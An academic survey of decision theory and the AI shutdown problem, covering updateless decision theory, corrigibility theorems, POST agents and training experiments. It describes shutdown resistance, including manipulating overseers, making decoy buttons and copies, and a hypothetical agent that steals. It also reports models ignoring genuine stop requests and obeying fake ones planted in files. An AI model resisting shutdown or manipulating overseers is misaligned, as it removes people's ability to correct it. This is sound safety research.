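The new rule would still be odd, because it would take one box or two depending on when the predictor made its prediction. If the prediction came before the rewrite, the rewrite can't affect the contents of the box, so the agent has no causal reason to adopt a rule that takes one box in that case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can you control the past* reports that people call this rule "Son-of-CDT".

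Evidential decision theory has a similar problem when the boxes are transparent. An agent that can see the contents learns nothing more about them from its choice, so the theory now recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Before looking, an evidential agent would therefore want to commit to taking only the first box, whatever it sees.

Meacham also describes a case, due to Frank Arntzenius, where the predictor only supplies information. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If it will win, it does better to win $2 than $1, and if it will lose, it does better to lose $1 than $2, so an evidential agent bets on the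 Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. An agent that ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees every time expects to gain $7.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposes a rule that treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result may also appear elsewhere, such as in a predictor's model of the agent. An agent that follows this rule takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky argues that both causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate such an agent in a large class of problems.

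### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, shows the conflict most clearly. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45.

But once you have seen heads, paying is a pure loss, because the $100 was only ever available on tails. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. Both would also have accepted a binding commitment to pay if someone had offered one before the toss. Three conditions conflict here:

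- The agent updates on all its evidence and takes the action that is best by its current beliefs.
- The agent never wishes that it had bound itself beforehand to act differently.
- The agent may face problems in which its payoff depends on what it would have done after seeing something else.

The third condition is easy to overlook because standard results about evidence exclude such problems. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence if it will update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility. His proof assumes that what the agent would do after one observation doesn't affect its payoff after another. Omega's offer violates this assumption because refusing on heads costs the agent $100 on tails.

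### Choosing by the beliefs you started with

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, gives up the first condition. An updateless agent can still act differently on heads and tails, but it evaluates its possible responses using its prior instead of its updated beliefs, so it pays the $10.

Whether the agent pays depends on the odds. If it knows from the start that the coin lands heads with probability p, a policy of paying is worth $100 × (1 − p) − $10 × p on average, which is positive only if p is less than 10/11, or about 0.91. At p = 0.9 the policy gains $1 on average, and at p = 0.95 it loses $4.50.

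Demski and colleagues consider a coin whose bias the agent doesn't know but can estimate from demonstration tosses. At first every bias is equally likely. What the agent should do depends on how Omega checks. If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if that chance is below 10/11.

Omega might instead average over all the demonstrations the agent could have seen, and award the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent pays. Then the agent should always pay. If a set of demonstration tosses had probability q in advance, being willing to pay after seeing them raises the chance of the award on tails by q. This is worth $50q in advance, because tails had a prior probability of 1/2, and it costs at most $10q. So the agent should pay even if the demonstrations leave it almost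 certain that the coin favours heads. An updateless agent therefore behaves as if it had updated on the demonstrations exactly when Omega takes them into account in its check.

Dai proposed two versions of the theory. After observing o, UDT 1.0 takes the action a with the highest value of

E(utility | my response to o is a),

where E is the expected value under the prior. It treats its responses to other observations as uncertain facts about the world. This can go wrong when several of its choices have to fit together. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased but a note telling it which attempt this is. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability g that its other press is green, then green is worth $10g and red is worth $5(1 − g). An agent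 that starts with g below 1/3 presses red both times and gets $5.

UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once, meaning a plan for what to do after every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, so it presses green twice.

### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Most of the theorems so far prove that nothing meets all of a given set of conditions. Demski and colleagues instead look for assumptions under which an updateless agent would not want to modify itself. The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to this agent, because it maximizes expected utility instead of acting only on proofs.

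The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, called policy fairness. It requires that utility depend on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder and then act as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are equally good under policy fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

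Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the environment could otherwise penalize agents for keeping their decision rule. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) similarly assumes that an agent's decision theory affects its utility only through the act it leads to. If agents' models of the world are also correct, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory, and a third rule does at least as well as any other.

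Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem for UDT 1.1 very satisfying. One enormous calculation settles every choice in advance, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. UDT 1.0 leaves room for such trust, because it makes each choice when the occasion arises. Their better theorem about UDT 1.0 has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and it can't force a further self-modification.
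- *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewiring yourself to press green later is worth the same as pretending to rewire yourself and then pressing green anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option that scores highest. The agent can look for the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. It must expect to do at least as well by leaving the later action to this calculation, whatever the result turns out to be, as it would with the best pair it can name.
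- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action that scores best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose.

To see how the proof works, suppose the agent is considering rewiring itself now so that it will press green later. Fine-grained fairness implies that this is worth the same as a pair of ordinary actions, pretending to rewire now and pressing green later, which is worth no more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent loses nothing by leaving the later action to the best-pair calculation. Action coordination implies that this calculation selects the same action as UDT 1.0, which the agent already knows it will use. So some ordinary action it can take now is worth at least as much as rewiring.

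We can also read this as an impossibility theorem, since it proves that at least one of the five assumptions must fail whenever a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to modify itself. With the red and green buttons, action coordination fails, because pressing green belongs to the best pair but red may look better on its own. The theorem doesn't prove that all five assumptions are necessary, and an appendix reaches the same conclusion from a slightly different list.

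Demski and colleagues worry most about faith in joint argmax, the assumption that an agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Suppose an agent thinks pressing green later is worth $10, but values "whatever my calculation selects" at only $9 because it isn't sure the calculation will select green. It would then rather fix green in advance. The assumption rules out such doubts. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that has to think before it can choose usually won't have this knowledge, so the theorem leaves out much of the uncertainty that made self-trust difficult.

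### Possible future selves as voters

An agent's choice can also be evidence about its circumstances, so the agent may rate its options differently once it has chosen. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs, 2010) treats the agent's possible future selves as voters, one for each option it might take, and decision rules as ways of combining their votes. The paper proves that no decision rule can meet both of two conditions that each seem necessary for an adequate rule.

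In Newcomb's problem, a rule that follows unanimous votes disagrees with a rule that compares how well each self expects to do. The voters are the self that has taken one box, who believes the first box contains the million, and the self that has taken both, who believes it is empty. Both think that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so they vote unanimously for both boxes. But the self that took one box expects to be far richer, so the second rule favours taking one.

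The analogy helps to explain why the main rules all have counterexamples. Evidential decision theory goes wrong in medical versions of Newcomb's problem. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, the theory would advise against smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. Causal decision theory and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory also have counterexamples. These rules already use numerical utilities, so counting strength of preference, which is one way around Arrow's theorem, doesn't help here.

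One objection is that we shouldn't always let future selves vote. Someone who takes an addictive drug may be glad afterwards that they took it, but that is hardly a reason to take it. Briggs, however, is mainly concerned with choices that change what the agent believes, not what it wants.

### Keeping a belief that the evidence no longer supports

A similar conflict arises for beliefs alone. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that reasonable conditions on how beliefs change clash with the natural requirement that a rational person's beliefs always fit their present evidence, and rejects that requirement.

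Suppose you use a machine to make a perfect copy of your kitchen and everyone in it, including you. Afterwards, you and the copy have the same experiences and apparent memories. If your evidence consists of these, it doesn't favour your being the original or the copy, so you should become about 50 percent confident that you are the copy. Schwarz thinks you should remain sure that you are the original, because you knew in advance everything that would happen and have learned nothing that gives you a reason to change your mind.

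Someone who does change their mind is open to a Dutch book. On Monday they pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they once went to school. After the copying they're no longer sure they had a childhood, so they sell the ticket back for 60 cents and lose 30 cents. They could also deceive themselves. A person who has found a lump that might be cancer could arrange for 100 copies of themselves whose lumps are all harmless, and then become confident of being one of the copies.

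One reply is that evidence that depends on the past distinguishes the two, since only the original genuinely remembers school. Schwarz answers with a case where this makes no difference. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and someone tosses a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. On heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 people and does not split you. On tails, it splits you into 99 people and does not split Pedro. All 100 people then wake up in separate, identical rooms.

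You wake and can tell that you aren't Pedro. If you treat yourself as equally likely to be in any of the rooms, the chance of not being a Pedro is 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 1/2.

But you knew beforehand that you would wake up like this, and you were 99 percent sure of heads. Schwarz says you should still be 99 percent sure.

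Philosophers such as Brian Hedden hold that what you should believe now depends only on your present state of mind. On this view, losing money across several days is no evidence that you were irrational on any one of them. Schwarz replies that conditions on how beliefs change apply to a process. Someone who sees two apples go into an empty box and one come out should believe that one is left, and we can't explain why without saying how their earlier belief should carry over. That seems right about the apples, but the copying case is less clear. The copy has the same dispositions as the original, so if the original stays confident, the copy will be just as confident, but wrong. Schwarz's answer works only if the copy doesn't count as a continuation of the person who walked into the kitchen, and he admits that this isn't obvious.

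Schwarz's argument doesn't support paying Omega. Seeing heads is evidence about the coin, so Schwarz's agent updates on it as usual. Updateless decision theory adds that the agent should keep choosing by its old probabilities even after seeing heads.

### Bad priors and commitment races

An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its prior. This is a serious problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, because the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. To keep the benefit of the deal, the agent has to choose using the beliefs it had before calculating the digit. But if it treats every calculation this way, it will always choose using its earliest beliefs, which are its worst.

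Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to guarantee this, partly because it's unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

The problem gets worse when agents interact. Suppose two agents each choose whether to insist or give way. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both give way they get 0, and if both insist they get −50 each. An agent whose prior puts a 90 percent chance on the other giving way expects 4 from insisting and −1 from giving way, so it commits itself to insist. It also has reason to commit before learning anything about the other agent, since an opponent who knows that it responds to threats can exploit it. Researchers call this a commitment race, and if both agents reason this way, each loses 50.

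Defenders of updatelessness reply that "learn more first, then respond" is also a policy, so an updateless agent will choose it whenever it is best. This is true, but the agent judges what is best by its prior, and it may need the information it is avoiding to find out that the prior is wrong. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, accepts in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent that only wants to maximize expected value by a fixed prior should be updateless. Soto still expects such agents to do worse on average in complex environments and to coordinate badly. An agent could instead update on only some kinds of information, but nobody has a general method for deciding which.

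### Does a rational rule have to endorse itself?

We could also keep updating and deny that a rule has to recommend itself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this view in 2004 with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking each one is slightly better than refusing it, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept some large finite number and stop. They conclude that she is unlucky to lack this ability and that her decision rule is not at fault.

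Meacham objects that this only shows that Eve would do better in a different situation. If no rule could save an agent that can't bind itself, we might excuse every rule that fails to. But Meacham describes a rule that would save Eve, which he calls "committal decision theory". Under this rule, which is very close to UDT, agents should do whatever they would initially have wanted to bind themselves to do. He admits that it has drawbacks too. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar for the company, because the best plan is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

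*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) goes further and argues that a theory that recommends against using itself can't be correct. If it were correct, using it would be irrational, because that is one of its verdicts. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that is always right about what is rational.

A causal decision theorist can reject the last step, because someone with the correct rule may earn less when a predictor pays people for having a different one. Allan Gibbard and William Harper said that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Pettigrew's results don't cover this dispute, because he assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice. Passing his test also proves little by itself. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case passes, since every rule can do equally badly in the worst case.

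Pettigrew also points out that a tool that fails in one situation may do well enough in others to compensate. Counterfactual mugging alone therefore doesn't show that an agent should give up updating. Whether it should depends on how often it expects to meet such problems and how much it would lose elsewhere by trusting its prior.

Part of the disagreement may be about what a decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Christiano's view that much of it is a "semantic disagreement" about which questions are interesting. "What should I do now that I have seen heads?" and "What kind of agent should I have become?" can have different answers. Someone who builds an agent that can rewrite itself has to consider both questions. Even if causal decision theory is right about which acts are rational, an agent that follows it will replace that theory when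 the agent expects to meet a predictor, so the builder has to know what the replacement will do.

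## Shutdown and the demand for complete preferences

A builder who can't be sure what an agent will turn into needs a way to switch it off. The agent may have a reason to interfere, because it can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, defines the shutdown problem as designing a capable agent that meets three conditions:

- It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
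- It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

A machine that does nothing meets the first two conditions, so the difficulty lies in adding the third.

Nate Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem in 2015 as part of a broader property they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent also doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and his coauthors showed that agents that maximize expected utility often have an incentive to press the button, get someone else to press it, or prevent it from being pressed. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 9 if it shuts down. Any easy way of making shutdown less likely then raises its expected utility. If shutdown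 is worth 11, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. It has no reason to interfere only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and any small change in its prospects would give it one.

Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility that always keeps the two values equal. But an agent with this correction behaves as if it were certain it would never shut down, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

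### Three theorems about the button

Thornley proved three theorems that cover more than expected utility maximizers. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Say that the chance of a press is then 50, 10 or 90 percent. The theorem has six conditions:

- *Option set independence.* Whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is available.
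- *Backward induction.* It predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation.* Two histories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button are equally good.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.* It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it considers equally good.
- *Transitivity.*
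- *Better chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, with Y as the alternative.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. Backward induction turns the three actions into gambles on the same two outcomes. Under the two indifference conditions, having tampered with the button doesn't make either outcome better or worse. By the Better Chances condition, the agent then chooses the gamble with a 90 percent chance of the outcome it prefers.

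This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack such a preference if its preferences are transitive, complete and independent of the option set. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts lacks a preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. By completeness, the two are exactly equal in value, so by transitivity a short life with 4 facts is better than the long life with 2. If the agent ranks lives of each length by the number of facts, from 0 to 5, it can lack a preference about at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life.

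Manipulating the button usually requires the agent to give something up, which might deter it. The third theorem addresses this possibility. It keeps the second theorem's three conditions and adds two more. One is that two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The other is patience, a willingness to accept less now for enough more later.

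The notation (50, 0, shutdown) describes a life in which the agent finds 50 facts at the first step, none at the second, and then shuts down. A good researcher would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, so suppose the agent prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown). Suppose it also considers (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown) equally good, since the extra step yields nothing. By transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step if this stops someone from shutting it down at the second.

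A perfectly patient agent, which doesn't care when it finds its facts, would give up 100. In general, the theorem implies that a patient agent will sometimes give something up either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and more patient agents will give up more. Since an impatient agent can't do much useful work, making an agent more useful tends to make it harder to switch off.

### Looking for a condition to break

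Thornley treats the theorems as a guide to design. To be sure an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button, we have to be sure it violates at least one of the conditions. For each condition, he asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. In 2024 he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

An agent without backward induction can't think even one step ahead, and one that violates better chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Training the agent to dislike tampering looks more promising, but an agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button may still use misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons or copies of itself that ignore the button. Its dislike of tampering may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large prize. The remaining option was to give up completeness, which Thornley was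 already exploring.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that indifference to button manipulation is much less plausible once a person has asked the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on will turn out badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't regard obeying and disobeying as equally good. Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He is right that the theorems don't show that real agents will resist shutdown, since this depends on what the agents care about. But Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and such an agent may understand a request without caring about it.

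Current language models usually stop when asked, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in real developers' sessions. In about 61 percent of the failures in developers' sessions, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, although some had agreed to stop and merely chosen the wrong command. Models can also stop too readily. When it had no way to check requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones planted in files. These results don't establish whether the models have stable preferences about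 shutdown of the kind the theorems describe.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them exactly equal. Slightly improving one option can distinguish this from exact equality. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had considered pistachio and mint exactly equal, they would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio.

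*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps in their preferences between lives of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

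It might seem that this agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between a short life and a long one, because it can't completely rule out any length. It chooses between lotteries that give different probabilities to the same lengths. His argument about these choices has four steps:

1. Given a few other conditions that competent agents should meet, POST extends to lotteries. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths.
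2. An agent that lacks a preference between several prospects won't pay to change their probabilities. If you don't mind which flavour a wheel selects for you, you won't bribe the person who spins it.
3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this neutrality. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, a neutral agent chooses it.
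4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. A neutral agent therefore doesn't resist.

Suppose training has gone badly and the agent cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to run for longer.

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
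|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

The fourth step has exceptions. If the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, the agent could block the button without giving anything up. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown, but Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since this is easier, and the copies would be neutral too.

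Neutrality doesn't settle what to do when one action is better for a short life and another for a long one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases. The agent adds up its expected utilities for each length of life and ignores how likely each length is. It acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. Such a person can still invest for the future, but may also be reckless. In one example, an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99 percent chance of still running if it works and a 1 percent chance if it steals. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing brings in $1 more for each length, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley answers that the agent will also let us shut it down and retrain it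 to obey the law.

### Training agents to choose at random

Standard training often produces agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. To get random choices between lengths, Thornley and his coauthors place an agent in the same situation many times, without letting it remember its earlier choices, and reduce the reward for lengths it has chosen often. On the ith run, they multiply the reward by

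λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for the long one and about 1.11 for the short one. The reward itself is the share of the best possible result for the chosen length, so the agent still has a reason to do well.

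*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models and to smaller agents that move around a grid. For the latest language-model results, reported in the revised version, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each with a good and a bad option for both a short and a long life. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. A separate set of 500 prompts tested neutrality by letting the models accept a lower score for each length of life to make a longer life more likely. This trade always raised the expected score.

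| Average result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long life | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Both models almost always chose a good option over a bad one of the same length. They also became less likely to accept a lower score in order to influence shutdown, which is the more important result because the training prompts never offered that choice. It supports Thornley's argument that POST leads to neutrality. But a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score for this, and these models still did so with a probability of 23 to 30 percent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so didn't lower its score, and even when it raised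 the score for every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

The agents on grids collected coins and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. On 200 grids that they hadn't seen in training, they scored about 0.75 for how randomly they chose between lengths, where 1 is an even split. They collected about 74 percent of the coin value available for the length they chose, a share 11 or 18 percent higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reported the first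 experiment with this reward, which used much simpler agents and didn't test them on new grids.

Thorstad objects that this measure of performance leaves out a large loss of usefulness. If delaying shutdown gave access to a million coins, the agent would still delay it only half the time, and would receive the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues agree that the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They haven't yet tested Thornley's claim that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too. Some of the loss is unavoidable, though, because an agent that always chose the longer life to get more coins would have exactly the preference that makes agents resist shutdown.

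### Will the gaps close as the agent plans ahead?

Incomplete preferences seem to leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent has mint ice cream with chocolate chips, and someone offers to swap the ice cream for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with. In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will follow plans that are worse than others available to them. A capable agent would then have a reason to complete its preferences.

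Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers with a rule for choosing over time. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless a better plan was available to it earlier. After swapping the chips for pistachio, it refuses plain mint because it could have kept the chips. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule and reasoning backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

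A harder case for incomplete preferences involves chance. Let A be a good long life, A− a slightly worse long life and B a short one. If a coin lands heads, the agent is heading for A− and can switch to B. If it lands tails, the agent is heading for B and can switch to A. In either case, the agent has no preference between its two options. But never switching gives it an even chance of A− and B, while always switching gives it an even chance of A and B, which is better. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to switch both times, as if it preferred A to B and B to A−. The chance of an early shutdown is still one half, but the agent now controls which coin result leads to it, and has moved it from tails to heads.

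Petersen argues that predictable behaviour of this kind doesn't mean that the agent has completed its preferences. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. Petersen also proves limits on how far an agent can come to act as if its preferences were complete when it meets choices it had never considered. Choices that involve no new options have no such effect. This is a good answer about what the agent prefers, but the people responsible for the button care about what it does, and in the coin case its plan is a problem even if its preferences never change.

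Thornley accepts that neutral agents can behave like this. In one of his examples, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss leaves the agent with the prospect of high earnings. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings for a longer life from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves its expected earnings for a shorter life at $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. But once the coin has landed, a neutral agent won't itself pay to resist shutdown, so it has to arrange the resistance in advance. Thornley expects this to be costly and usually easy for people to notice.

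This reply doesn't fit well with his answer to the ice cream swaps, which is that agents can make a plan and stick to it. An agent that could stick to any plan wouldn't need the robot, because it could plan to resist shutdown after a good toss and then do so. Petersen's rule requires less, because it only applies when the agent has no preference between its options. It would stop the agent from accepting plain mint without making it carry out a plan to resist shutdown that it no longer prefers to follow. So designers should want agents that can remember what they gave up but can't bind themselves to act against their later preferences.

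### A short list of safety goals

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi took a different approach in 2025, first proving a limit on aligning agents to many values at once. In his model, multiple agents, including people, have to reach approximate agreement on multiple objectives. With enough agents or objectives, this requires a burdensome amount of communication, no matter how intelligent the agents are or how much computing power they have. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers have to choose which objectives matter most.

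In a second paper, Nayebi proposes five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the assigned task. Each has its own utility function, weighted so that no gain on a less important objective can make up for a loss on a more important one. For example, if the task can add at most 1 to the agent's total utility and ignoring a shutdown request subtracts 10, no success at the task can make up for ignoring the request. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a simple game with an off switch. He also proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation over many steps, even if the agent has learned each utility function with a small error. If someone can tamper with the agent, no program can decide in general whether it will ever commit such a violation, but a program can check whether it will do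 so within a limited period.

A weighted sum of utilities gives complete preferences, so Nayebi keeps completeness, the condition that Thornley drops. His agent violates indifference to button manipulation, because it cares directly about deferring to people and keeping the switch accessible. Thornley's doubts about training an agent to dislike tampering therefore apply to Nayebi's proposal too. Nayebi's guarantee holds only if training gets the safety goals nearly right, and it is hard to specify everything that counts as keeping a switch accessible. Training for POST requires only the length of a trajectory, which is easy to observe. Thornley expects this to make POST easier to instil reliably, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared it with alternatives.

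### Is completeness a norm of reason?

Utility theory needs completeness because single numbers can't represent a preference gap like the one between pistachio and mint. This limitation of the numbers doesn't show that such gaps are irrational. Robert Aumann, who developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, found the condition hard to accept even as a norm.

The main argument that completeness is a norm is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Thornley points out that this argument also assumes it is irrational for preferences between options to depend on the past. Petersen's agent lets the past affect its preferences when it refuses plain mint because it used to have chocolate chips. That refusal seems sensible, so the case for completeness as a norm is weak.

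Dropping completeness doesn't remove every conflict with expected utility theory, however. On Thornley's account, real choices are between lotteries over the same lengths, and his final rule gives the agent complete preferences over those lotteries. But the agent still violates another condition, independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, independence requires it to prefer an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. The agent with the robot violates this because it won't pay to resist shutdown after the coin has landed, but beforehand it prefers an arrangement that makes resistance more likely. Agents that violate independence also face arguments that they can be exploited. Petersen's results under uncertainty don't obviously cover these agents, because those results represent an agent by a set of ordinary expected-utility functions.

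A designer can build an agent with incomplete preferences even if rationality requires complete ones. Thornley wants an agent that lets people switch it off, and he doesn't mind if some philosophers would call it irrational. But if developers later train the agent on long tasks where running for longer earns more reward, it may come to prefer longer lives. The experiments so far don't test whether POST would survive such training.

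## Whether ideals of rationality must be jointly attainable

Nearly all the repairs described so far drop a condition, weaken it or change the model. Few theorists keep every condition and conclude that agents must simply fall short. One reason is a short argument that a proved conflict always refutes at least one condition. Suppose a theorem shows that no agent can meet both A and B. The argument has three premises:

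1. Rationality requires A, and it also requires B.
2. If it requires each of two things, it requires both together. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration.
3. It never requires the impossible. In the usual slogan, "ought" implies "can".

The first two premises imply that an agent ought to meet both conditions, and the third implies that this is false. Anyone who accepts the second and third premises must therefore conclude that rationality doesn't require A or doesn't require B.

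### Do separate duties add up?

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, illustrates Williams's view with Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. On this view, she ought to keep each promise, but it doesn't follow that she ought to keep both, just as she can keep each but can't keep both. Similarly, the forum post *Agglomeration of 'Ought'* points out that someone who can afford a Prius and can afford a Camry may not be able to afford both.

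Beirlaen objects that we often need to combine duties. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or do some other national service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We can conclude that he ought to do the other service only by combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore suggests that duties combine only when it is possible to fulfil them together.

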